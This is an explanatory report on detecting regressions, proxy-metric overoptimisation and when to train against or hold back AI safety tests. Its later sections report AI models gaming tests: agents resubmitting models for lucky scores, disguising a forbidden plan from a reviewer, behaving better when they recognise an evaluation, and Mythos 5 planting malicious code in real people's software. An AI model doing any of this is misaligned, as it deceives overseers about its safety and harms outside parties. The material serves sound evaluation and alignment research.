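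Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated biocreep in software that diagnoses patients. A new version could replace the old one if it was better on one of two accuracy measures and at most 5 points worse on the other. The policies differed in which earlier versions they used for comparison. One of the measures was sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the software identifies:

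| Comparison required | Final sensitivity, proposals slowly getting worse | Final sensitivity, proposals improving then alternating | Average sensitivity, proposals improving quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first version kept) | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| First version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

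In the first simulation, comparing each new version only with the last one let small losses add up to 7 points. Comparing only with the first version prevented this, but in the second simulation it let later gains slip away, because a version could lose most of them and still beat the original. Comparing with every approved version avoided both problems, though it delayed good updates when proposals were improving quickly. A team that can compare against only two versions could use the first and the best so far.

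### Measuring in smaller pieces

Meta tries to catch each small loss individually. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that monitors software on millions of servers for changes that make it run slower or use more computing resources. One of Meta's main platforms has about 800 such regressions a year, and the median one increases processor use by 0.048%. About a tenth of them increase it by only 0.005% to 0.01% each, but together these would waste around 4,000 servers.

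The smallest regression that FBDetect can find is proportional to √(variance ÷ number of samples). Even Meta could need weeks or years to collect enough samples if it measured only whole programs, so FBDetect measures each subroutine, a small part of a program, separately. If a subroutine accounts for 0.1% of processor use, a regression of 0.005% in the whole program is a 5% increase in that subroutine, which is much easier to detect. Meta runs FBDetect with two settings side by side on the same platform. One checks every half hour for regressions of 3%, and the other collects more data before checking for regressions of 0.005%.

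Developers can similarly divide a benchmark by subject. Suppose a benchmark has 20 subjects with 500 questions each, and accuracy falls by 4 points in one subject but stays the same in the rest. The overall score falls by 0.2 points, and a paired comparison has only about a 20% chance of detecting this. Testing each subject separately raises the chance to about 64%, even with the stricter threshold that 20 tests require. These figures assume 6% disagreement overall and 8% in the affected subject. Real losses can be concentrated in this way. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 had become worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law. Dividing the benchmark doesn't help if the loss is spread evenly across subjects.

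FBDetect compares recent data with roughly the previous ten days, so a loss too small to detect soon becomes part of the baseline. It therefore can't replace a frozen reference. Meta can accept this limitation because it collects enormous numbers of samples from normal operation, whereas an AI developer usually has to pay for each test answer.

### Guardrails and their cost

A *guardrail metric* is a measure that a change must not harm. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how the music service Spotify uses guardrails in its user trials. For example, a change meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail. Spotify releases a change only if:

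- at least one success metric has clearly improved
- the trial shows that no guardrail has worsened by more than its margin
- no metric has clearly worsened
- checks on the trial itself find no problems, such as an uneven division of users.

The second condition is much stricter than the third when there is little data. If a team has only 200 questions and the two versions disagree on 6% of them, a new version that scored 2 points lower would still pass the third condition, which checks for clear worsening. To pass the second, a guardrail with a 1-point margin, a new version would have to score almost 2 points higher than the old one. The third condition matters when there is a lot of data, because a large trial can show a definite loss that is still within the margin.

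Adding guardrails increases the chance of a mistake. If a team checks ten independent metrics for clear worsening, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it will get at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The team corrects for this by dividing the 5% by the number of metrics. Margin tests need a different correction because a change must pass all of them. Extra tests don't make a harmful change easier to accept, since it must still pass the test that covers the harm, but they do make a harmless change more likely to be rejected. With ten independent guardrails and 80% power for each, only 11% of harmless changes would pass. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore leave the 5% unchanged for these tests and increase the power of each one.

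Both corrections require more data. These illustrative figures are for 1-point losses or margins and 6% disagreement:

| Number of metrics | Chance of a false alarm from checks for worsening | Questions per metric to keep this at 5% | Chance that a harmless change passes every margin test | Questions per metric to keep this at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3,700 | 80% | 3,700 |
| 5 | 23% | 6,000 | 33% | 6,900 |
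| 10 | 40% | 7,000 | 11% | 8,200 |
| 20 | 64% | 8,000 | 1% | 9,500 |

The chances were calculated for 3,700 questions per metric. Related metrics tend to pass or fail together, so the true error rates would usually be less extreme. Ten guardrails with 8,200 questions each would cost about $330 per change at the earlier price for short programming questions, but almost $98,000 at the price for software repairs by an agent. Few teams could afford to test every change on agent tasks with margins this narrow.

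Strict guardrails can also stop progress. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) requires that a new model not get worse on any category of data. In one of its small experiments, every proposed model failed this test, so the old ones stayed in use, even though some of the new models had better average accuracy.

### Margins, allowances and reference versions

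A margin for each change does not limit the total loss. Forty changes that each lose just under 1 point could together lose almost 40 points. The team therefore also needs a *cumulative loss allowance*, the most that a property may fall relative to a frozen reference.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes comparing the main objective with the current version but protected abilities with a fixed reference. If the team replaces the reference, it must first compare the new one with the old one in a *bridge test*. The total loss then has a limit:

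greatest total loss = margin against the current reference + sum of the margins in all bridge tests

The limit holds only if the tests and the kinds of tasks stay the same, and even then there is a small chance of error, which the team sets in advance. Lonkar tested the statistical rules in a simulation, not on a real agent. With 5,000 test samples and 5,000 more to check the scoring for each measure, the rules accepted only 53% to 76% of updates that improved the main score by 25 points. The simulated data were as noisy as possible, so a real team might need fewer samples.

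Current tools cover much of the statistics. Ai2's olmo-eval reports standard errors and smallest detectable differences, and compares two checkpoints question by question. Kübler and colleagues provide a script for the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, and *evalci* (2026) introduces a library for paired comparisons that corrects for related questions and multiple tests. *EvalRx* (2026) uses the original version in every later comparison. Ai2's announcement of olmo-eval doesn't mention an allowance for cumulative loss, but a team could use a frozen checkpoint as one of the two being compared and record the total loss itself.

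A practical procedure, with illustrative numbers, could be:

1. **Set the allowance.** For each protected property, decide how much total loss users could tolerate, say 2 points. This should not depend on how much the test can detect.
2. **Freeze the reference.** Save the model with its prompts, settings and test software. Run it twice to measure the noise, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does before looking for real changes. Run it again if the hardware changes.
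3. **Compare each change with the last accepted version.** With 1,000 questions and 6% disagreement, this detects drops of about 1.9 points while the cause is still obvious.
4. **Compare with the frozen reference at intervals.** Require evidence that the total loss is below 2 points. At 15% disagreement, this takes about 2,300 questions if nothing has been lost, but 9,300 if the model has already lost 1 point. Decide beforehand what to do if the result is inconclusive, because adding questions until the version passes makes a false pass more likely.
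5. **Replace the reference rarely.** A team that expects two replacements could divide its 2 points into a 1-point margin against the current reference and half a point for each bridge test. Each bridge test would then need about 37,000 questions at 15% disagreement.

If the loss exceeds the allowance, the team may not be able to trace it to a single change. In the illustrative case, bisection needs far more questions as the blocks of changes get smaller. Detecting the 4-point loss from a block of 20 changes takes roughly 460 questions if disagreement is 12%. Detecting the 1-point loss from a block of five takes about 4,900 at 8% disagreement, and detecting the loss from a single change takes 93,000. Undoing a whole block, or repairing the property directly with further training, will often take less work than identifying every change that contributed.

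## Noticing when a fast measure has stopped working

A fast measure can predict its target property well when a team adopts it and badly a few months later. Optimisation favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour that the measure wrongly rewards, so the more a team relies on a measure, the more of that behaviour ends up in the system.

### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model (the fast measure) and tracked the score from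 the large one, which they called the gold score (the target).

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. The shape of the curve depended on whether the method was best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the language model itself.

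best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the losses build up. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

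The formulas imply that stopping early sacrifices little of the gain. A run that covers half the distance to the peak achieves 75% of the maximum gain with best-of-n sampling and 85% with reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning run that goes twice as far as the peak ends with only 61%. Overshooting is easier in reinforcement learning because the distance d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, while in best-of-n sampling it grows extremely slowly with the number of answers.

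Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the error follows a bell curve and is independent of true quality, the gold score keeps rising, but by less than the fast measure indicates. The selection formula gives the same result when the correlation ρ is positive and constant. The target can fall only if its relationship to the fast measure changes. Gao and colleagues think this happens because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model will keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

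Later work extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the peak depends on the amount of data. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a judge model with 70 billion parameters. The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the peak by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but both forms imply diminishing returns from more data.

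Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for how hard to optimise, in which the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-n sampling, a team with twice as many comparisons can therefore choose among roughly twice as many answers. Their theory describes where the gains level off but doesn't cover how steeply the score falls afterwards.

### Loops run by AI agents

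AI agents can now run a whole development loop, proposing changes, testing them and keeping the best. They test faster than people do, so a measure can stop working sooner. Three projects from 2026 recorded both a fast score and a better one.

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, had agents post-train a model with 30 billion parameters for a public competition in solving logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents tried different data and training settings, and a planning agent then wrote the search plan for the next round. The internal score came from the project's own test puzzles and the external score from the competition's public leaderboard:

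| Round | Internal score | External score | External gain per point of internal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | – |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | internal score fell |

In round 3, several candidates reached internal scores of 0.93 to 0.94. Much of the gain came from equation puzzles, the weakest category, which had long scored no higher than about 0.65 and now scored up to 0.82. The external score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. Yet both scores had risen in every round so far, and their correlation across the four versions was still 0.89. A team that checked only whether the two scores ranked versions in the same order would have seen nothing wrong. The ratio in the last column showed the problem much more clearly.

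The agents then gave equation puzzles less weight in training. The internal score for those puzzles fell, but the external score did not, so equations were apparently not limiting the model's performance. The planning agent stopped trying to raise the internal score and began looking for changes that might lower it while raising the external one. The final model scored 0.86, one point behind the leader, and placed eighth among about 4,000 entries.

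Shi and colleagues describe this reversal as a discovery by the system, though the planning agent already had fixed instructions to treat the leaderboard as the authority and to watch the gap between the two scores. The agents also read the leaderboard every round and chose their next changes accordingly, so it had become a second fast measure, and the final 0.86 is not the result of a held-back test. Four rounds leave little room for overfitting, so the figure is probably about right. But the last gain of 0.01 could be chance, and the project ran only once.

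*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) reports a much larger decline. Agents wrote programs that look for the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. They tested each program on data for 15 proteins, and Smith later scored a selection of the programs on a fuller benchmark with 53. The fuller score is the chance that a program rates a sequence the protein binds above a random stretch of DNA, so 0.5 is guessing. In the run with the worst decline, the fuller score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then dropped to 0.699, while the score on the 15 proteins kept improving. For agents with the shortest instructions, the fuller score rose from 0.859 to 0.874.

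The harm can also occur without the loop. Smith collected independent first drafts and asked what would happen if a team kept the one with the best fast score. In one pool of 114 drafts, the fast and full benchmark scores agreed well up to a fast score of about 0.87, but the draft with the highest fast score did badly on the full benchmark. A random selection of 15 drafts would include that draft only 13% of the time, whereas a search through all 114 would always choose it. The expected result therefore got worse as the number of drafts grew. In a second pool, which had no such draft, choosing among more drafts improved the result until the gains levelled off. A larger search is thus more likely to pick a rare candidate with a misleadingly high fast score, even if the measure is sound for nearly all the others.

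The third case involves a learned predictor, much like a reward model. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict how brightly variants of a fluorescent protein glow, using variants close to the natural one. They then froze the predictor and used it to guide a search. As the search moved further from the natural protein, the predicted scores of the chosen variants rose to about 5.6, while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

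The proposed system, Janus, keeps updating its evaluator. A language model uses the physics of the task to write small programs that estimate how good a candidate is. Janus fits these programs to the real test results so far, favours those that best identify the top candidates, and adjusts each program's influence as new results arrive. The estimates only determine which candidates get a real test, and a candidate must pass one to enter the pool of accepted solutions. Janus also sometimes tests candidates that the programs have not ranked, in case the programs all make the same mistake.

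Liu and colleagues tried Janus on five other tasks, including battery charging and the control of a chemical reactor, but not on the protein. It needed an average of 59.1% fewer real tests to get nearly as far as a search without fast evaluators, with reductions ranging from 17% to 83%. Because the comparison search had no evaluator, this figure measures the value of having one as well as the value of updating it. Experiments on two of the tasks measured the effect of updating separately. Janus's final improvement was 13% and 34% smaller when it could not write new evaluators, and 18% and 42% smaller when it could not adjust their influence after each result.

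An extreme case of fast testing is autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting validation text, measured in bits per byte. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The agent may not edit the evaluation code, which prevents the crudest form of cheating. But the agent judges every change by this one score, and the training recipe that gives the best result after five minutes may not be the best one for a run of several weeks. Among 100 changes with no effect, the best would also score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Repeating a winning run with a new random seed would expose a lucky result, but only longer training would show whether a real improvement lasts.

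### Why reused test sets have held up better

Researchers have tuned image-recognition models on the same few test sets for years, with surprisingly little harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

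Accuracy fell on the new images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. If researchers had overfitted their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, they almost reproduced the original ImageNet accuracies.

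Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison. During a competition, a public leaderboard shows scores on one part of the test data, and the final ranking uses another part only once. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two rankings in over 100 competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variation. There are exceptions, such as a physics competition described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). The team in first place on the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth.

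A reused test set differs from the failures above mainly in that it measures the same kind of thing as the target. Its only flaw is that it is a finite sample, so tuning can exploit luck but not a systematic error. The possible damage depends heavily on the sample's size. Suppose 1,000 models each have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent. The luckiest would score about 1.3 points too high on 10,000 images, but 13 points too high on 100. The 15 proteins in Smith's fast test were a much smaller sample than ImageNet. The frozen predictor in Janus was systematically wrong about unfamiliar proteins, which no number of test cases would have fixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites research in which the loss from tuning was worst with about 1,000 or fewer observations.

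Real models also vary less than those in this calculation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that models make similar predictions on the same images, so luck raises the best score by less.

The way researchers search for improvements may also protect them from overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied research agents that reused a validation set on eight tasks. They had another agent, which could not see the validation results, try to reproduce each solution from a description of at most 32 or 64 tokens. It largely succeeded. A description that short can hold little information about particular validation examples, so the original agents had mostly found strategies that work in general. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the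 validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those extra gains disappeared when another agent tried to reproduce them. A development team could check its own agents' solutions by having another agent try to reproduce them from short descriptions.

The good record of simple leaderboards may not extend to how developers now test language models. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) consider benchmarks that report many scores, which users can weight as they like. A test that reports a single ranking needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but one with enough separate criteria may have to grow with the square root. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would then require ten times as many questions instead of twice as many. This is a worst case, and Allouah and Duchi leave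 open how often ordinary development comes near it.

Commercial incentives can also distort a fast measure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and publish only the best result. Picking the highest of ten equally good versions inflates the score by about 1.5 standard errors. The inflated score can mislead the public, and also the company if it treats the score as a forecast.

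### Warning signs and what to do

A team can use the past ratio of target gains to fast gains to predict the next target gain. In the first two rounds of A-Evolve-Training, the external score rose by 0.8 points for each internal point. At that rate, the external score should have risen by about 7 points in round 3, when the internal score rose by 9, but it rose by only 1. A slow test of 1,000 questions is enough to detect this 6-point shortfall. If the two versions' results differ on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the gain is 1 point.

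A second warning sign is a gain concentrated in one sub-score, as with the equation puzzles. Such a gain can also come from a real breakthrough in one ability, so the team should check by reducing the emphasis on that category and seeing whether the slow score drops.

A fast score is also suspect when it is higher than any the team has checked. In Smith's pool of drafts, the fast measure stopped being reliable above a score of about 0.87. A team can record the highest fast score it has confirmed against the slow test, and run the slow test on any candidate that scores clearly higher.

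Fresh questions help to identify the cause. In these illustrative cases, a new version has gained 6 points on the usual fast test:

| Gain on new questions of the same kind | Gain on the slow test | Probable cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 points | None; the measure still works | Continue |
| 1 point | 1 point | Tuning to particular questions | Replace questions and limit feedback |
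| 5 points | None | The measure no longer predicts the target | Recalibrate the measure or drop it |
| 5 points | −3 points | Optimisation has passed the peak | Return to an earlier version |

When a team replaces questions, it should run both the old and the new version of the system on the new set. Comparing the old version's score on the old questions with the new version's score on the new ones would be misleading, since even the careful replacements by Recht and colleagues were harder than the originals. Replacing questions regularly keeps a team from tuning the system to particular questions, but it doesn't prevent the failure in the third row, because new questions of the same kind share the same systematic mistake.

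Limiting feedback means telling whoever proposes changes less about each result. *The Ladder* (2015) tested a leaderboard designed on this principle with 1,785 real Kaggle submissions, and the rankings hardly changed. Bertran and colleagues went further and told agents only whether each model had beaten the previous best. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 test examples, up to 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, this restriction guarantees with 95% confidence that the first accepted model's measured accuracy is within 2.4 points of its true accuracy, and the seventh's within 4.7.

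The drawback of showing agents only a total score is that they have less to learn from. In one of Smith's comparisons, agents that saw results for each protein reached an average fast score of 0.861, against 0.823 for those that saw only the total. This comparison used the fast score, so it doesn't show that the detailed results led to better programs.

To recalibrate a measure, the team runs the slow test on recent candidates and refits the measure to the results. It should include some candidates picked without using the fast measure, as Janus does, or it will never find good ones that the measure overlooks. Gao and colleagues calculate how much periodic retraining of a reward model could help. If a team covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by

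extra gain = β × d × ln k

At the distance where the gain from a single reward model would peak, retraining it once halfway (k = 2) would make the total gain 69% larger. The researchers did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good for the current answers as the first was for the original ones. Retraining also does not reduce the part of the shortfall caused by random error.

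If the slow score still doesn't improve after recalibration, the team should stop optimising the fast measure and choose the saved version with the best slow score. In Smith's worst run, going back to the mid-run program would have raised the full score from 0.699 to 0.844.

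## Which safety tests to optimise and which to hold back

When a fast measure has become unreliable through repeated use, a team needs a better test to recalibrate it against. The team may have only a few good tests for safety properties such as honesty and refusing to help with serious harm. Running them on every change, and improving the model until it passes, keeps the team from neglecting those properties. But optimising against a test can also teach the model to pass it without making the model any safer, so tests kept out of training give better evidence that the model is safe to release.

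### When developers test for safety

Developers usually publish a major model with a *system card*, a long document that describes its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. The company saves checkpoints during training, but the published results normally come from the final one, so they show how safe the finished model appeared but not when a property got better or worse.

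Much of the card concerns *alignment*, which is how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions and values. Anthropic checks material from training for cheating, lying and remarks about being graded, and monitors the model during internal use. It also tests the model with harmful requests, tests its honesty, runs an automated audit of its behaviour and examines the network's internal activity. Anthropic runs most of these tests itself, but outside organisations also test different versions of the model, for example with and without training to refuse harmful requests. Their findings contribute to the decision to launch. According to Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, has similar parts.

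OpenAI checks its models with fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Both companies therefore look for safety problems well before release. But a test's value as evidence depends less on when it is run than on what the developers do with the result.

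Many of these tests inform the decision to release a model but don't determine it on their own. In the behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than an earlier model, Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5. It was also more willing than recent Claude models to say things it knew were false when instructed to, if it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic released it anyway. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because of these results. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's risk assessments "a function of vibes" but thinks they usually lead to good decisions.

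### The case for optimising

A decline in honesty between versions is the kind of loss that frequent testing could catch early. Without any test, a team may not notice at all, as when OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes a more positive case, that training against proxies for good behaviour can help to produce it. (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.)

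In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this idea on a large scale. They had AI agents reduce ten alignment failures in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy, unsupported claims, privacy violations and hiding uncertainty. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

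Each score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven results. For example, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another would have an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of 20%. The evaluation also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

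The researchers held some tests back from the agents. They never showed the agents any benchmark's test questions, and they kept one further benchmark secret for each failure. The final check was Petri, a program that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the original model on the extra benchmark. Under Petri, the chosen methods did better on almost every failure and conversation length, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Petri results also improved as the optimised scores rose, so this amount of optimisation had not made the scores meaningless. Agents that optimised against only one benchmark, rather than several, did not find improvements that generalised.

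Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

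In a further experiment, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent had a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the checkpoint's alignment score under Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But this time the agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

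The study's main limit is that researchers already knew what each of the ten failures looked like and had public benchmarks for it. The results don't show that agents, or people, can train away a failure that nobody has described. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they checked only three general abilities, so the methods may have damaged others. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automating alignment research could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it.

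### Selecting with a test and training against it

The case for holding tests back depends on whether a team discards a model that fails and tries another, or trains it until it passes. Suppose a test consists of questions about invented medicines, and a model passes if it responds that it doesn't recognise them. If a model passes without having been trained on this test, it is probably cautious about other unfamiliar subjects too. Training on the test could produce the same caution, but it could also teach the model to detect invented names while still making up answers about real drugs. If the second change is easier to learn, training will probably produce it first.

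The difference can be large. Suppose that 20% of candidate models are bad, and that a test catches 90% of the bad ones but wrongly fails 10% of the good ones. The share of bad models among those that pass is

b × (1 − c) ÷ (b × (1 − c) + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

where b is the share of bad candidates, c is the share of bad models that the test catches, and f is the share of good models that it wrongly fails. These illustrative results assume that training against the test lowers c to 30%:

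| Use of the test | Bad models before the test | Bad models caught | Bad models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 20% | 90% | 2.7% |
| Training that only hides faults | 20% | 30% | 16% |
| Training that repairs half of the bad models | 10% | 30% | 8% |
| Training that repairs nine in ten | 2% | 30% | 1.6% |

In this example, training therefore beats selection only if it really repairs more than about 83% of the bad models. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that training can repair a good deal when the failure is well understood and the tests are varied. They don't show how much worse the optimised tests had become at catching the models that were still bad.

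Selection can only find a good model if there is one among the candidates. If 80% of the candidates were bad instead of 20%, then 31% of those that passed would be bad. Candidates from the same laboratory also share much of their data and training, so they may all have the same fault. In that case, drawing more of them would cost more without improving the result.

Repeated selection weakens the guarantee even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose the test's errors are random and the team gives every failed model up to four more attempts. A bad model's chance of passing at least once then rises from 10% to 41%, and 9% of the models that pass are bad. Of the 1,601 methods from Chen and colleagues' agents, 39 involved cheating, and 26 of those resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden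 plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported.

Errors can also accumulate because a team builds each version on the last one that passed. Suppose that each round of changes spoils 20% of good versions and the test catches 90% of the newly spoiled ones. A fault that slips through stays in all later versions, which pass as often as good ones do. Bad versions would then make up 2.7% of those that pass after one round, 19% after five and 48% after ten. Using a different test for the first time after round five would cut the share from 19% to 2.5%, if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. This is a strong reason to keep at least one test out of the loop.

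### When a model recognises the test

Holding a test back keeps its questions out of training, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in a UK government test. Using readings of the model's internal activity, Anthropic found that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit conversations, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The 96% and 43% figures differ partly because a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion.

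Reading a model's written reasoning will not reveal every case in which it recognises a test. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5's awareness of tests was "not always verbalized". The ability to recognise tests is also spreading between companies. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such ability to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

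cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction isn't obvious. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

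An experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the more worrying pattern. In one task that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than Opus 5.5 across a set of such tasks, but it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work. They are compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line hinted at the test's purpose as well as revealing that it was a test.

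If models behave better when they recognise a test, the effect can be nearly as damaging as training against the test. Suppose that half of the bad models in the earlier illustration recognise the test and behave well during it. The test then catches 45% of bad models instead of 90%, and 13% of the models that pass are bad, even though no one has optimised anything. Training on recognisable tests adds a further problem, because it rewards good behaviour only in situations that look like tests. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to limit this by rejecting methods that made the model more aware of being tested.

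A failed test keeps its value as evidence better than a passed one. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes it is in a simulation.

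Good behaviour is harder to interpret. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they knew they were being tested. Developers also can't count on monitoring to make up for weak tests, because *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening.

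### Comparing the compromises

How much a team can safely optimise depends on how many different tests it has for a given behaviour. Sycophancy has several public benchmarks, so a team can use some in development and hold back others. For a rare failure that takes thousands of trials to measure, the team may have only one good test, and training on it would leave no good test for checking the result.

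The easiest compromise is to split one test's questions into a development set and a held-back set. Like fresh questions, the held-back set reveals tuning to particular questions but not a flaw that both sets share, such as a grader that scores confident answers as honest. It also has to stay unused during development. Chen and colleagues used their extra benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so they treat only Petri as the final test of those methods.

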